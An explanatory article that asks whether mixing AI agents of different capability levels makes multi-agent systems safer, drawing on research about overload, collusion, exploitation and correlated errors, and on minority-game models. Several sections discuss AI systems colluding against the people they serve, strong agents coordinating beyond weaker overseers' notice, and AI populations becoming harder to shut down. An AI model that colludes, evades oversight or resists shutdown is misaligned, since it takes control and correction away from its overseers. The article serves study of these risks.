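# Mixing AI Systems of Different Capability Levels as a Safety Goal

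## What a mixed population of AI systems is, and what it is compared with

Mixing capability levels is the idea in AI safety that a group of AI systems acting side by side may be safer when its members differ in capability than when they are all equally capable. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, describes a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel, each with its own AI software deciding when to transmit. If too many transmit at once, critical alerts arrive late or get lost. In a ward with ten such devices, all ten could run a large model, all ten could run a small one, or two could run the large model and eight the small. The question is whether the mixed ward is safer than either of the other two, and in what respect.

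An agent here is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, usually a language model with tools. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, forms a plan, picks an action, carries it out through an external tool and stores the result. When several agents share an environment, each agent's actions affect what the others observe next, so the group can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would not predict.

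An agent's capability level is how well it performs across tasks. A population is mixed if its members' capability levels differ, and uniform if they are the same, whether all weak or all strong. The capability gap is the difference in level between two interacting agents. Uniform scaling means raising every agent to the same higher level, as would happen if every manufacturer in the ward moved to the newest large model.

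### Why model size is only a rough guide

Many studies sort agents into "large" and "small" by their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Parameters are easy to count, but the safety goal concerns capability, and parameter count and capability fairly often don't match.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability from test results instead. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and fitted the equation

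score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small model, has a capability of 1.66, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60. A pair of these models would therefore be nearly uniform in capability, even though their names suggest a mix.

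Among models with published sizes, larger ones do not always score higher. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave 23 such models 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 54% right, while Mistral-7B, more than ten times its size, got 40%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 85% and the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4-Scout 83%, a difference too small to rank them on 100 questions.

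Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single capability number is a simplification. Their equation underestimated several Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated them on a benchmark that involves images. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met its standard for an employee.

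A model's capability level therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and it is safest to use tasks close to the ones the agents will perform. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) does this for six models, ranking them on a question-answering test called MuSiQue before combining them into teams. Its "strong" tier is relative to those six models and includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which comes from the cheap end of Google's range.

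### Four kinds of diversity

Papers on groups of agents often use "heterogeneous" for any difference between the agents. Qi and colleagues apply it to agents that differ in model, responsibility, capability or information. When discussing mixed capability levels, it helps to distinguish four kinds of diversity: capability, maker, values or goals, and role or information. A population can have any one of these without the others.

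At the top of the market, AI systems from different makers often have about the same capability. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its index of model ability. A ward that ran five devices on each would have two makers and practically one capability level. It might still behave differently from a ward with one maker, because models from one family tend to resemble each other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents in teams mixing three families (Qwen, Llama and Ministral) were less correlated with one another than agents in unmixed teams.

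The agents in a group can have different information but be otherwise identical. In a hidden-profile task, each member has only some of the facts, and the group has to pool them to find the answer. *Consilience* (2026) includes groups in which every agent is the same model, Qwen3-32B, and only their information differs.

The clearest examples of the remaining two kinds come from one set of pricing experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents set prices as competing sellers, and changed one thing at a time. To vary goals, they told one seller to maximise profit over a long horizon and the other over a short one. To vary capability, they gave both sellers the long horizon but ran one on a 32-billion-parameter model and the other on a 14-billion-parameter model. They also varied information by limiting one seller's access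 to its competitor's past prices.

The distinction matters because only some differences between sellers lowered prices substantially. Two identical patient sellers settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when the sellers had different goals and to 7% when they had unequal information, but it was 21% when they were models of different sizes. These results support the claim that "diverse" agents collude less when the diversity is in goals or information, but give no grounds for expecting the same from a mix of large and small models.

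### Five dangers

"Safer" also needs to be defined, because a mix could reduce one danger and leave another unchanged or make it worse. Five dangers come up in the research, each with its own measure.

Overload is the state in which agents demand more of a shared resource than it can supply. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses a simple version in which each of N agents decides every round whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity C, and the system overloads if the number of requests exceeds C. The usual measure is the share of rounds in which this happens. With four agents and two units, agents that each tossed a fair coin would overload the system in an average of 5 out of 16 rounds, or 31.25%, a reference point for agents that reason about what to do. The same category includes other simultaneous failures, such as many agents dropping out at once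 for the same reason.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) gives the example of two hardware stores on the same street whose pricing assistants are built on different models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Researchers measure collusion by how far prices or profits rise above what competition would produce. The firm that raises the price may not be the one that profits, so a market-wide average can fail to show who bears the cost.

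A mix of AI systems can create the danger that stronger agents exploit weaker ones. A strong agent bargaining with a weak one may get better terms simply because it is more capable, and the people the weak agent represents lose out. A natural measure is to compare what a weak agent earns against a strong opponent with what it earns against an equal.

Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems make on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. They matter most where several agents check the same thing, because a second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Communication between agents can make this worse. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares groups of communicating agents with the same agents working alone, and finds that the groups ended with less variety of opinion in 98 of 108 comparisons. The agents working alone also lost 44% of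 their variance on average, so a study without that comparison would have overstated the effect of communication.

The remaining danger is loss of oversight, where people can no longer tell what their systems are doing or correct it. People increasingly rely on other AI systems for oversight, and a weaker system may have to check a stronger one. The key measure is the share of wrong or harmful actions that the overseer catches, and how that share changes as the capability gap grows.

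The same population can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the hospital ward, eight small models that tend to hold back might keep the channel clear, so the ward would do well on overload, but it would do badly on exploitation if the two large models took most of the transmission slots.

### What a fair comparison needs

A mixed population has to be compared with two others, one in which every agent is weak and one in which every agent is strong. If two large and eight small models overload the channel less often than ten large ones, the reason may only be that small models cause less overload, in which case ten small models would be better still. The result supports mixing itself only if the mix also does better than the all-weak population, or comes close to it on safety while doing more useful work. Useful work has to be counted because agents can easily be safe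 by being inactive. Mori and Johnson note that agents can always reduce overload by requesting less often, but that this leaves capacity unused.

Ferreira and colleagues come close to making the full comparison, but they measured accuracy rather than safety. They sorted models into strong, middle and weak by measured accuracy and had teams of three debate test questions for three rounds. The table gives results for the teams without middle-tier members. Its last column, calculated from the scores of the all-strong and all-weak teams, shows what each team would score if replacing a strong member with a weak one always lowered the score by the same amount.

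| Team | Accuracy | Straight line between the uniform teams |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7% | 87.7% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 81.6% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Both mixed teams beat the straight line but lose to the all-strong team, so whether mixing works here depends on the baseline, and published studies use different ones. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares each mixed team with the average of its members' uniform teams, which is easier to beat than the best of those teams. None of its six mixed teams beat that average on coordination. *PACE* (2026) re-examines a debate method that sends each call at random to one of two models. The mix always beat the average of its two single-model versions, but under one of the debate formats it lost to the better of them. *Understanding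 Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that a mixture beat the best single model on formal-logic questions when both used the same number of agents.

The number of agents has to stay fixed because crowding alone can change which population does better. Johnson found that the ranking of his populations reversed at about one unit of capacity for every two agents, so a study that compared ten small models with four large ones on the same channel could get almost any result.

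Ideally, total computing power should stay fixed as well, which is harder. *Dr. MAS* (2026) lists prices of $0.30 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a 7-billion-parameter model and $0.06 for a 3-billion one. If each of ten agents used a million tokens, an all-large population would cost $3.00, an all-small one $0.60, and two large with eight small $1.08. Holding both the headcount and the budget fixed would mean letting the small models think longer or try more often. Even then, whether two populations use the same computing power depends on which tokens are counted. When Ferreira and colleagues matched debating agents with independent attempts by the same model, the two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents kept rereading each other's answers. Equally capable models can also differ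 in cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, though Astra's cost per task was only about 40% of Fable's.

A mixed team's results also depend on which model takes which role. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, one mixed team of three models scored 5.0 on coordination when a Gemini model played the warrior, and 8.6 after the models swapped roles and Gemini played the miner. *Consilience* also finds that moving the same four models between positions can materially change the result. A study that tests only one arrangement may therefore be measuring the effect of that arrangement rather than the effect of mixing models.

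The most common fault, though, is changing maker and size together. *Dr. MAS* compares a team of three 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with a team that uses one such model as verifier and two 3-billion-parameter Llama models to search and answer. The teams performed almost equally well, and the paper concludes that a strong verifier is enough. But the Llama models differ from the Qwen models they replaced in maker as well as size, and the comparison changes only the models that search and answer. It also lacks a team of three small models, so the strong verifier may have contributed nothing.

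Johnson's experiment has a similar difficulty. His seven agents ran on six models from three families, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, so an effect of "model diversity" could come from family, size or both. He compared them with a calculated population of identical agents, each requesting access by an independent random draw at a rate matched to capacity. The comparison therefore shows how the diverse group did against well-calibrated chance, but not how it would have done against seven copies of the smallest or the largest model.

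Mori and Johnson compared groups of large commercial models with groups of small ones. Each group had four agents and capacity for two, and overload occurred in 72.5% of rounds for the large models and 53.8% for the small. Each group drew on the same three makers, which improves the comparison. However, the "large" group included both GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it was probably quite mixed in capability. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned to the agents. In a separate test with only large models, where groups of three competed for one unit, overload ranged from 25% when all were cautious to 89% when all were optimists. Personality alone produced a spread of 64 points, so the 19-point gap between large and small models could easily reflect an uneven allocation of prompts. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison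 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Better designs separate the effect of mixing capability levels from the effect of mixing models. *Collective Emergent Alignment* tests single-model teams, teams that combine two models from the same tier, and teams with one weak, one middle and one strong model. Comparing the first two kinds of team shows the effect of mixing models when capability stays roughly level, and comparing the last two shows the additional effect of a wider capability spread. Ferreira and colleagues do something similar with a simpler rule, which is that no team may contain two models of the same vendor and generation. Their all-strong and all-weak teams are therefore as varied in lineage as their mixed ones, so the teams differ mainly in capability.

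## Arguments for and against mixing capability levels

People who expect a mixed population to be safer than a uniform one give four main reasons. Systems that differ from one another may fail at different times, and they may find it harder to collude. Weak systems may be less dangerous, so using them wherever they suffice means fewer dangerous systems are in use. Agents that train among much stronger agents may learn restraint. Each reason rests on its own assumptions, and some of the reasons favour using only weak systems over using a mix.

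### Failing at different times

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that variation in a population of AIs limits cascading errors and makes risks less correlated. Similarly, farmers plant several varieties of seed so that one disease can't destroy a whole field, and investors spread their money so that one bad event can't ruin them.

The argument for mixing capability levels assumes that agents fail together when they respond to the same situation in the same way, and that agents at different capability levels respond differently. If both assumptions hold, a hospital ward that uses both large and small models will less often have every device fail at once.

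Few people would dispute that similar agents tend to fail together, but a difference in capability may not make agents dissimilar enough to avoid this. A small model trained on the same data as a large one might make all of the large model's mistakes and some of its own, and would then never be right when the large model was wrong.

Mori and Johnson suggest that greater reasoning capacity may make agents act alike, which could help explain why their large models caused more overload than their small ones. If they are right, the overload comes from having many strong reasoners, and a group of only small models might do better than a mix.

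Where agents vote or check each other's answers, mixing levels also has a cost. Hendrycks cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote is more accurate than a single member if the members err independently and each is right more than half the time. He adds that a jury of adults and toddlers doesn't get this benefit. His point concerns groups that combine humans with far more capable AIs, but it applies to small models too. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, two weak models are each right with probability p, and all three err independently. The majority is right with probability

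p² + 2(0.9)p(1 − p) = 1.8p − 0.8p²

At p = 0.6 this comes to 79.2%, so the group does worse than the strong model alone. It matches the strong model only when p reaches 0.75. Three independent strong models would score 97.2%. A voting group can therefore tolerate a moderate capability gap but not a large one. The calculation doesn't apply to overload, because a device that holds back for a poor reason still leaves room on the channel.

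Hendrycks treats variation mainly as a danger. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions. He also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem from evolutionary theory, according to which the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. Variation also makes the AI population more resilient, which helps it spread and could make it harder for people to shut part of it down if they need to.

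If firms copy strong agents more often than weak ones, a mixed population will shift toward strong agents. Suppose two agents in ten are strong, and each strong agent leaves 1.5 times as many copies as a weak one in every round of purchasing. The ratio of strong to weak agents starts at 0.25 and grows by half each round. Strong agents are in the majority after four rounds and make up over 93% of the population after ten. On these assumptions, unless someone maintains the mix, the population becomes almost uniformly strong and loses any safety benefit the mix provided.

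Hendrycks's main worry is selection for selfishness. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so he expects the less scrupulous agent to win more often. This variation also exists in uniform populations, since companies can give equally capable models different instructions. Mixing capability levels would make the problem worse if the less scrupulous agents were also more capable, but uniform scaling wouldn't remove it.

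### Making collusion harder

Having AI systems check one another only helps if they don't conspire against the people they work for. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed a way to use very powerful AI without having to trust any single system. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints an adapted version of his argument on collusion. The argument's main premise is that collusion gets harder to establish as the actors' capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. The other premise is that designers can arrange this diversity and have practical reasons to do so, since competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers. Drexler concludes that a group can give trustworthy answers even if its members are individually untrustworthy.

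Capability comes first in that list, but it is a small part of the detailed argument, which consists of six pairs of opposed conditions. The table summarizes Drexler's pairs. The last column adds how a mix of capability levels would probably affect each one.

| Eases collusion | Disrupts collusion | Likely effect of mixing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Could shrink the number that need to collude |
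| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Could let strong agents succeed without the weak |
| Similar actors | Diverse actors | Adds one kind of diversity |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | None |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, hard to observe | None |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No such common knowledge | Weak agents may understand less |

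Drexler's examples of diverse actors have different histories or opposed objectives, and he assumes that the components may all be superintelligent. In the organisation he describes, competing systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other competing systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work. Equally capable systems could fill all of these roles. The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues fit the idea that useful diversity need not come from capability, because differences in information and goals reduced prices a good deal, while differences in model size hardly did.

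Critics reply that systems much smarter than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so that the designers hadn't foreseen. Each system might predict the others' reasoning well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. Humans couldn't make or check such predictions, so the systems would leave them out.

In a mixed group, the strongest agents could coordinate among themselves and dominate the weaker ones, which might understand too little to take part or object. If they did, a conspiracy in a ward of ten would need only two members instead of all ten.

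Suppose, for illustration, that collusion fails if any agent exposes it, and that each strong agent has a 20% chance of exposing it.

- If all ten agents are copies of one strong model and always decide alike, the collusion survives with probability 80%.
- If the ten are equally strong but decide independently, it survives with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.
- If two copies of the strong model work with eight different weak models, each half as likely to expose the plot, it survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9⁸, or about 34%.
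- If the eight weak agents are also copies of one model, the figure is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
- If the weak agents notice nothing, it returns to 80%.

In this example, the mix does better than a population of clones but worse than ten strong, independent systems. Most of the benefit comes from independent decisions. The weak agents help only to the extent that they can recognise a plot by more capable systems, and whether smaller overseers can do this in general is an open question.

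Drexler's remaining remedies, such as restricting communication and limiting what each system knows about the others, don't depend on capability level. They may be hard to apply to language models, which learn from much of the same text and often operate on the open internet. If they fail, making some of the systems weaker probably won't adequately replace them.

### Using the least capable system that suffices

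Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies this principle to AI agents and recommends adjusting their permitted scope as the task changes. *The Family of "Least X" Principles* extends it to capability with a "principle of least intelligence", which gives each component only the minimum cognitive capability for its task. With model size as a rough proxy for capability, this means using a specialised model with one billion parameters for simple classification instead of a general one with 70 billion.

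The argument for mixing capability levels is that a less capable system can do less damage if its goals turn out to be wrong, partly because elaborate deception takes a lot of reasoning. Since tasks differ in how much capability they need, using the least capable system that can do each one would leave fewer dangerous systems in use than using the best available model for every task.

Under this policy, a mixed population is a by-product of some jobs being harder than others. If all ten devices in a ward do the same easy job, the ward will have only weak systems, and if they all do hard jobs, it will have only strong ones. The case for a mix is its usefulness, since it should do nearly as much work as an all-strong population with fewer systems that could cause serious harm.

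Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017) concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky writes that at that stage a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous, so the first AGI should carry out whatever plan needs the least dangerous thinking from it. But the plan also has to stop later AGIs from destroying the world, which sets a lower limit on capability. One organisation's careful use of weak systems does not restrain another organisation's strong one.

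Developers may also have little reason to choose weak systems. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes systems that are capable enough for their work but lack the further abilities that would make them dangerous in combination. It predicts that the leading laboratories will keep developing whichever capabilities are most profitable if business continues as usual.

Limiting what AI systems are permitted to do is an alternative to limiting their ability. *The Family of "Least X" Principles* treats the two limits as independent, and describes a system with a highly intelligent component that writes code but can't deploy it, and a moderately intelligent security checker with wide access. A population of equally capable agents with narrow permissions might get much of the same protection as a population of mixed ability. A comparison that gives the small models both less ability and less access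 can't show which limit made them safer.

A more basic difficulty is that the policy judges systems one at a time, but agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe as a group, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. In their construction, a sender of type k only sends the number k to its partner. A receiver of type k runs a dangerous program if it gets the number k, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because the sender runs no programs and the receiver gets no message. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

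So no list of approved agents can sort all pairs correctly. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would have to be on the list, and so would sender 2 and receiver 1. But then the list would also allow sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. Franco and Gershenson also describe a case that separate monitors would miss. Two agents run harmless programs one after the other, the second using the first one's output, and together the two steps amount to a dangerous program that neither agent requested.

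These proofs show that unsafe combinations exist but don't estimate how common they are among real agents. Making all the agents equally capable doesn't avoid the problem. In another of the paper's constructions, the agents follow one simple rule table and differ only in which neighbours they can message, yet checking the safety of the whole group is PSPACE-hard, which means computer scientists don't expect an efficient method to exist. The results still undermine the inference from "most of these systems are too weak to be dangerous" to "this population is safe". Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, make the same general point about security, and add that harmful coordination can look like ordinary interaction even to someone who sees every message.

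Weak agents can also become dangerous in large numbers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models an AI population that gains resources from successful attempts, such as cyberattacks, and loses members to defences. When the agents work alone, the population grows only if each agent's capability is above a threshold. When they collaborate, their chance of success rises with their number, and the population grows once it passes a critical size. The paper presents this as a toy theory that doesn't make precise predictions about real populations, but it gives a reason why a safety policy that counts only strong systems could overlook a large group of weak ones. It recommends enlarging deployed populations gradually and testing how their joint capability changes.

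A safety rule that works for one population of agents may also fail for another. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents in games where they had to contribute enough to reach a shared funding threshold, and varied the rules for what happened if they fell short. The safest rule for one population could be the least safe for another, although one rule did worse than the paper's reference standard in every population, by 11 to 67 percentage points. The study varied which models were in the population but did not isolate the effect of capability. Still, it suggests that a regulator who approved a rule for ten large models would have to test it again if eight of them were replaced with small ones.

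Misuse is a further risk, since someone who wants to do harm can combine a strong safe model with a weak unsafe one.

### Learning restraint from stronger agents

The remaining argument comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post by ozb, who says the idea isn't fully thought through and asks whether anyone has discussed it before. The proposal is to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, among other agents with wildly different levels of intelligence. Almost every agent could assume that it would eventually meet a much smarter one. The environment would reward agents for returning cooperation, with a bias towards cooperating, and would require them to work together to get the resources they need.

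Proponents of mixing capability levels hope that agents will respect weaker ones because they want stronger ones to respect them. Suppose an agent gains g by exploiting a weaker agent and later, with probability q, meets a stronger agent that treats it the same way, causing it a loss of L. Restraint is the better choice if qL is greater than g. For the strongest agent, q is zero, so it has no such reason to hold back, even though its restraint matters most. It might also infer that it is the strongest, particularly once it leaves the training environment.

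ozb has a partial answer, which is that many lesser agents can gang up on a stronger one. The effect of numbers that *Ecology of AI Agents* treats as a threat would then act as a safeguard. But this works only if the weak agents can coordinate faster than the strong ones, and it fails if the capability gap is so wide that no coalition can close it. ozb would also train each agent to detect and defeat newcomers that disturb the balance, which means deliberately teaching AI systems to fight other AI systems.

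Even if the idea works, it mainly supports mixing capability levels during training, because agents that learned lasting restraint among unequals could later work among equals. The rewards for cooperation might also produce the restraint without mixing, so an experiment would need a comparison group that trained among equals under the same rewards.

### Many AIs without a mix of levels

Much writing in favour of a world with many AIs could be mistaken for support for mixing capability levels. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a single extremely powerful AI, built by trustworthy people, with a plural world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He prefers the plural world because plural societies have proved more resilient, and because concentrated power led to some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. But if almost everyone has a powerful AI,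 capability is close to equal. Naam's argument is about who controls AI, so a world of equally strong AIs with millions of owners would satisfy it. One reader, Rod Deyo, objected in a comment that diversity isn't automatically good, and compared it to having many kinds of weapons of mass destruction.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) calls for an open research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. That would add another frontier developer, which again points towards equal capability levels. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* objects to single points of failure and favours, among other things, specialist AIs that may become superintelligent in one narrow field. These systems would have different abilities, but each could be at the highest level in its own field. The post also concedes that several powerful rivals would bring a continuous risk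 of takeover attempts.

Some of these proposals would work less well if the AIs differed greatly in capability. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) responds to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, which predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Such checks need parties with roughly comparable power. A court that couldn't understand the laws would be a poor check on the legislature, and a weak AI could be a poor check on a strong one for the same reason. "Agentic neurodivergence", the proposal in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, also relies on differences in goals and values.

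Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue for diverse teams of AI agents on other grounds, chiefly that they will make more scientific discoveries than one superintelligent agent. Diverse teams explore more possible solutions, and they can give cautious work to some members and speculative work to others, which one researcher would find hard to combine. They also keep unpopular hypotheses alive for longer. The paper's example is the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. An influential mid-century study seemed to rule it out, but a few dissenters kept working on it until they found decisive evidence.

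Singer and Garzino Demo come closest to addressing mixed capability levels when they cite a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They take it to show that a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently difficult problem. The diverse group's members may be individually less able, so the result allows for weaker agents. The group benefits because its members use different methods, and one can make progress where another gets stuck. A small model that uses a large model's methods less skilfully would add little. A team that finds more solutions also isn't necessarily safer, since the same breadth of search would help a team looking for ways around a safeguard.

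### What each argument predicts

If systems at different capability levels fail at different times, a strong and a weak agent should share fewer errors than two strong agents, even when all come from the same developer. A mixed population should also overload a shared resource less often than an all-strong or all-weak population of the same size. An overload rate between those of the two uniform populations would not support this argument. Hendrycks's account of selection implies that strong agents' share of the population will rise over time unless prices or rules limit it.

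If different capabilities hinder collusion, prices or other signs of collusion should fall as the capability gap widens, with the agents' developers, goals and information held constant. If the strongest agents can dominate the rest, they should keep coordinating no matter how many weak agents are present, and the weak agents' losses should grow with the gap.

The argument for using the least capable system that can do each task implies that replacing strong agents on easy tasks will reduce harm without much loss of useful work. It also implies that harm should depend mostly on how many strong agents remain, and that tests of individual agents should predict the group's behavior fairly well. It would count against the argument if weak agents that are safe individually often cause harm in groups, especially above a certain group size.

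ozb's idea implies that agents trained among unequals will treat weaker agents better than agents trained among equals do, and will continue to do so after they become the strongest. If they stop when no stronger agent is present, the training has taught them only to avoid punishment.

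## Mathematical models of populations with mixed ability

If agents at different capability levels fail at different times, a mixed population should overload a shared resource less often than an all-strong or an all-weak one. Physicists tested a version of this prediction in the late 1990s, using simulated agents simple enough that the results can be explained by hand. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on the related problem of markets in which some participants forecast better than others. Neither group was studying AI safety, and "ability" in their models is much narrower than the capability of a language model.

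### How the minority game works

The physicists used the minority game, a repeated game in which each agent picks one of two options and those on the less crowded side win. According to *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* (Johnson and Hui, 2003), Challet and Zhang devised it as a simpler form of Brian Arthur's puzzle about people who decide every week whether to go to a bar that may be too full. In the hospital ward, the two options could be two wireless channels.

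After each round, every agent learns only which side won. An agent's memory, m, is the number of past results it can use. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. An agent with m = 1 knows only the last winning side, so it has four possible strategies: always choose side 0, always choose side 1, choose the side that just won, or choose the side that just lost. In general there are 2^m histories and 2^(2^m) strategies, which gives 256 strategies for a memory of 3 and about 18 billion billion for a memory of 6.

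At the start, each agent draws s strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, it gives a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, including those it didn't use. In the next round, it follows the strategy with the most points. Memory represents capability, because an agent with a longer memory can respond to longer patterns. The number of strategies determines how much an agent can adapt.

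Agents with equal memories crowd together because they see the same history, award the same points and often hold the same strategies. Many of the 256 strategies for m = 3 are nearly identical, and in practice the full set behaves like 2 × 2³ = 16 distinct strategies. An agent that draws seven strategies has a chance of 1 − (15/16)⁷, or 36%, of holding whichever of the 16 currently scores best. Among 101 such agents, about 37 will therefore make the same choice. Almost no agents consistently make the opposite choice, because that would mean following the worst-scoring strategy, which an agent does only if it holds nothing better. The crowd's side tends to become the majority and lose, the strategy drops in the rankings, and the crowd moves to another strategy.

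With m = 6 there are 128 distinct strategies, and the chance of holding the best one falls to about 5%. The crowds are much smaller, so the two sides stay closer to balance.

The usual measure of group performance is W, the average number of wins per agent per round. At most 50 of 101 agents can be in the minority, so W can't exceed 0.495. A low W means that one side is often overcrowded while places on the other go unused, so it roughly corresponds to overload.

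### Mixing memories of 3 and 6

In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game* (1999), Johnson, Hui and colleagues simulated 101 agents with seven strategies each. Some agents had a memory of 3 and the rest had a memory of 6. The simulations covered every mix from all large-memory agents to all small-memory agents, with 32 runs for each. Average winnings peaked at about 35 small-memory agents and 65 large-memory ones, where they were higher than in either uniform population.

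The peak disappeared when Johnson and colleagues had the agents respond to a random history instead of the real results, which helps to explain why it occurs. Small-memory agents leave patterns in the sequence of winning sides that are too long for them to notice but short enough for agents with a memory of 6. The large-memory agents can act on these patterns only if the history is real.

The peak also shrank as the agents had fewer strategies, and it was no longer visible when each had two. Large-memory agents still won more than half the time when there were few of them. So strong agents among weak ones kept their advantage even when the group as a whole no longer gained from the mix.

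Johnson and colleagues account for the peak with a short formula. An uneven split wastes possible wins, so W falls as fluctuations grow:

W ≈ 0.5 − σ/N

Here N is the number of agents and σ is the standard deviation of the number on one side. Let x be the share of agents with a memory of 3. Because these agents crowd, their fluctuations are proportional to the size of their group, C₃xN, and those of the large-memory agents are C₆(1 − x)N. If the two groups behave independently, their variances add up, and

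W = 0.5 − [C₃²x² + C₆²(1 − x)²]^(1/2)

A mix helps in this formula because two independent groups often lean in opposite directions and partly cancel out. W is highest when x equals C₆²/(C₃² + C₆²). Johnson and colleagues put this optimum at x ≈ 0.18, where W ≈ 0.428, which implies that C₃ is about 0.17 and C₆ about 0.08.

These values are close to those calculated from the sizes of the crowds. *Trader Dynamics in a Model Market*, a follow-up by Johnson, Hart and colleagues, gives an expression for C in terms of how many agents use each strategy. For a memory of 3, one crowd of 36% of the agents dominates. Its members move together to one side or the other, which produces a standard deviation of half the crowd's size, so C₃ is about 0.18. For a memory of 6, many small crowds move separately, and adding their variances gives a C₆ of about 0.086.

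The table shows what the formula gives for four populations, using the values implied by the stated optimum.

| Population | Share with memory 3 | W | Winners per round, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large-memory | 0% | 0.420 | 42.4 |
| Best mix according to the formula | 18% | 0.428 | 43.2 |
| Best mix in the simulation | 35% | 0.421 | 42.5 |
| All small-memory | 100% | 0.330 | 33.3 |

Giving every agent a large memory instead of a small one adds about nine winners per round, and the best mix adds less than one more. Uniform scaling would therefore deliver most of the available improvement here. Under the formula, a mix produces more winners than the all-large population only while small-memory agents make up less than about 36% of the total.

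The simulation differs from the formula in two ways. It peaks at 35% small-memory agents, almost exactly where the formula's benefit runs out, and its winnings are generally higher than the formula predicts. The follow-up paper also found that the formula's predictions were too low. Johnson and colleagues suspect additional, unintended cooperation between the agents. That would make sense if large-memory agents tend to move against the small-memory crowd, because the two groups would then offset each other more than independent groups do. The formula omits this effect, so it probably understates what mixing can achieve.

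Still, the formula gives a higher score when groups act independently, and it has no separate term for a difference in ability. Two equal groups of large-memory agents that acted independently would score 0.443, better than any mix of memories 3 and 6. In the actual game they wouldn't act independently, because agents with the same memory respond to the same history. Giving agents different memories is one way to make them more independent, but by this formula any other way would work equally well. By the same approximation, 101 agents that chose at random would score 0.450, which is better than either arrangement.

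A wider capability gap makes mixing less useful, because weaker agents help break up the strong agents' crowds but also form a crowd of their own. If the weaker agents crowded twice as heavily, with a C of 0.34, their best share of the population would fall from 18% to about 5%, and the gain over the all-strong population would shrink from 0.008 to 0.002.

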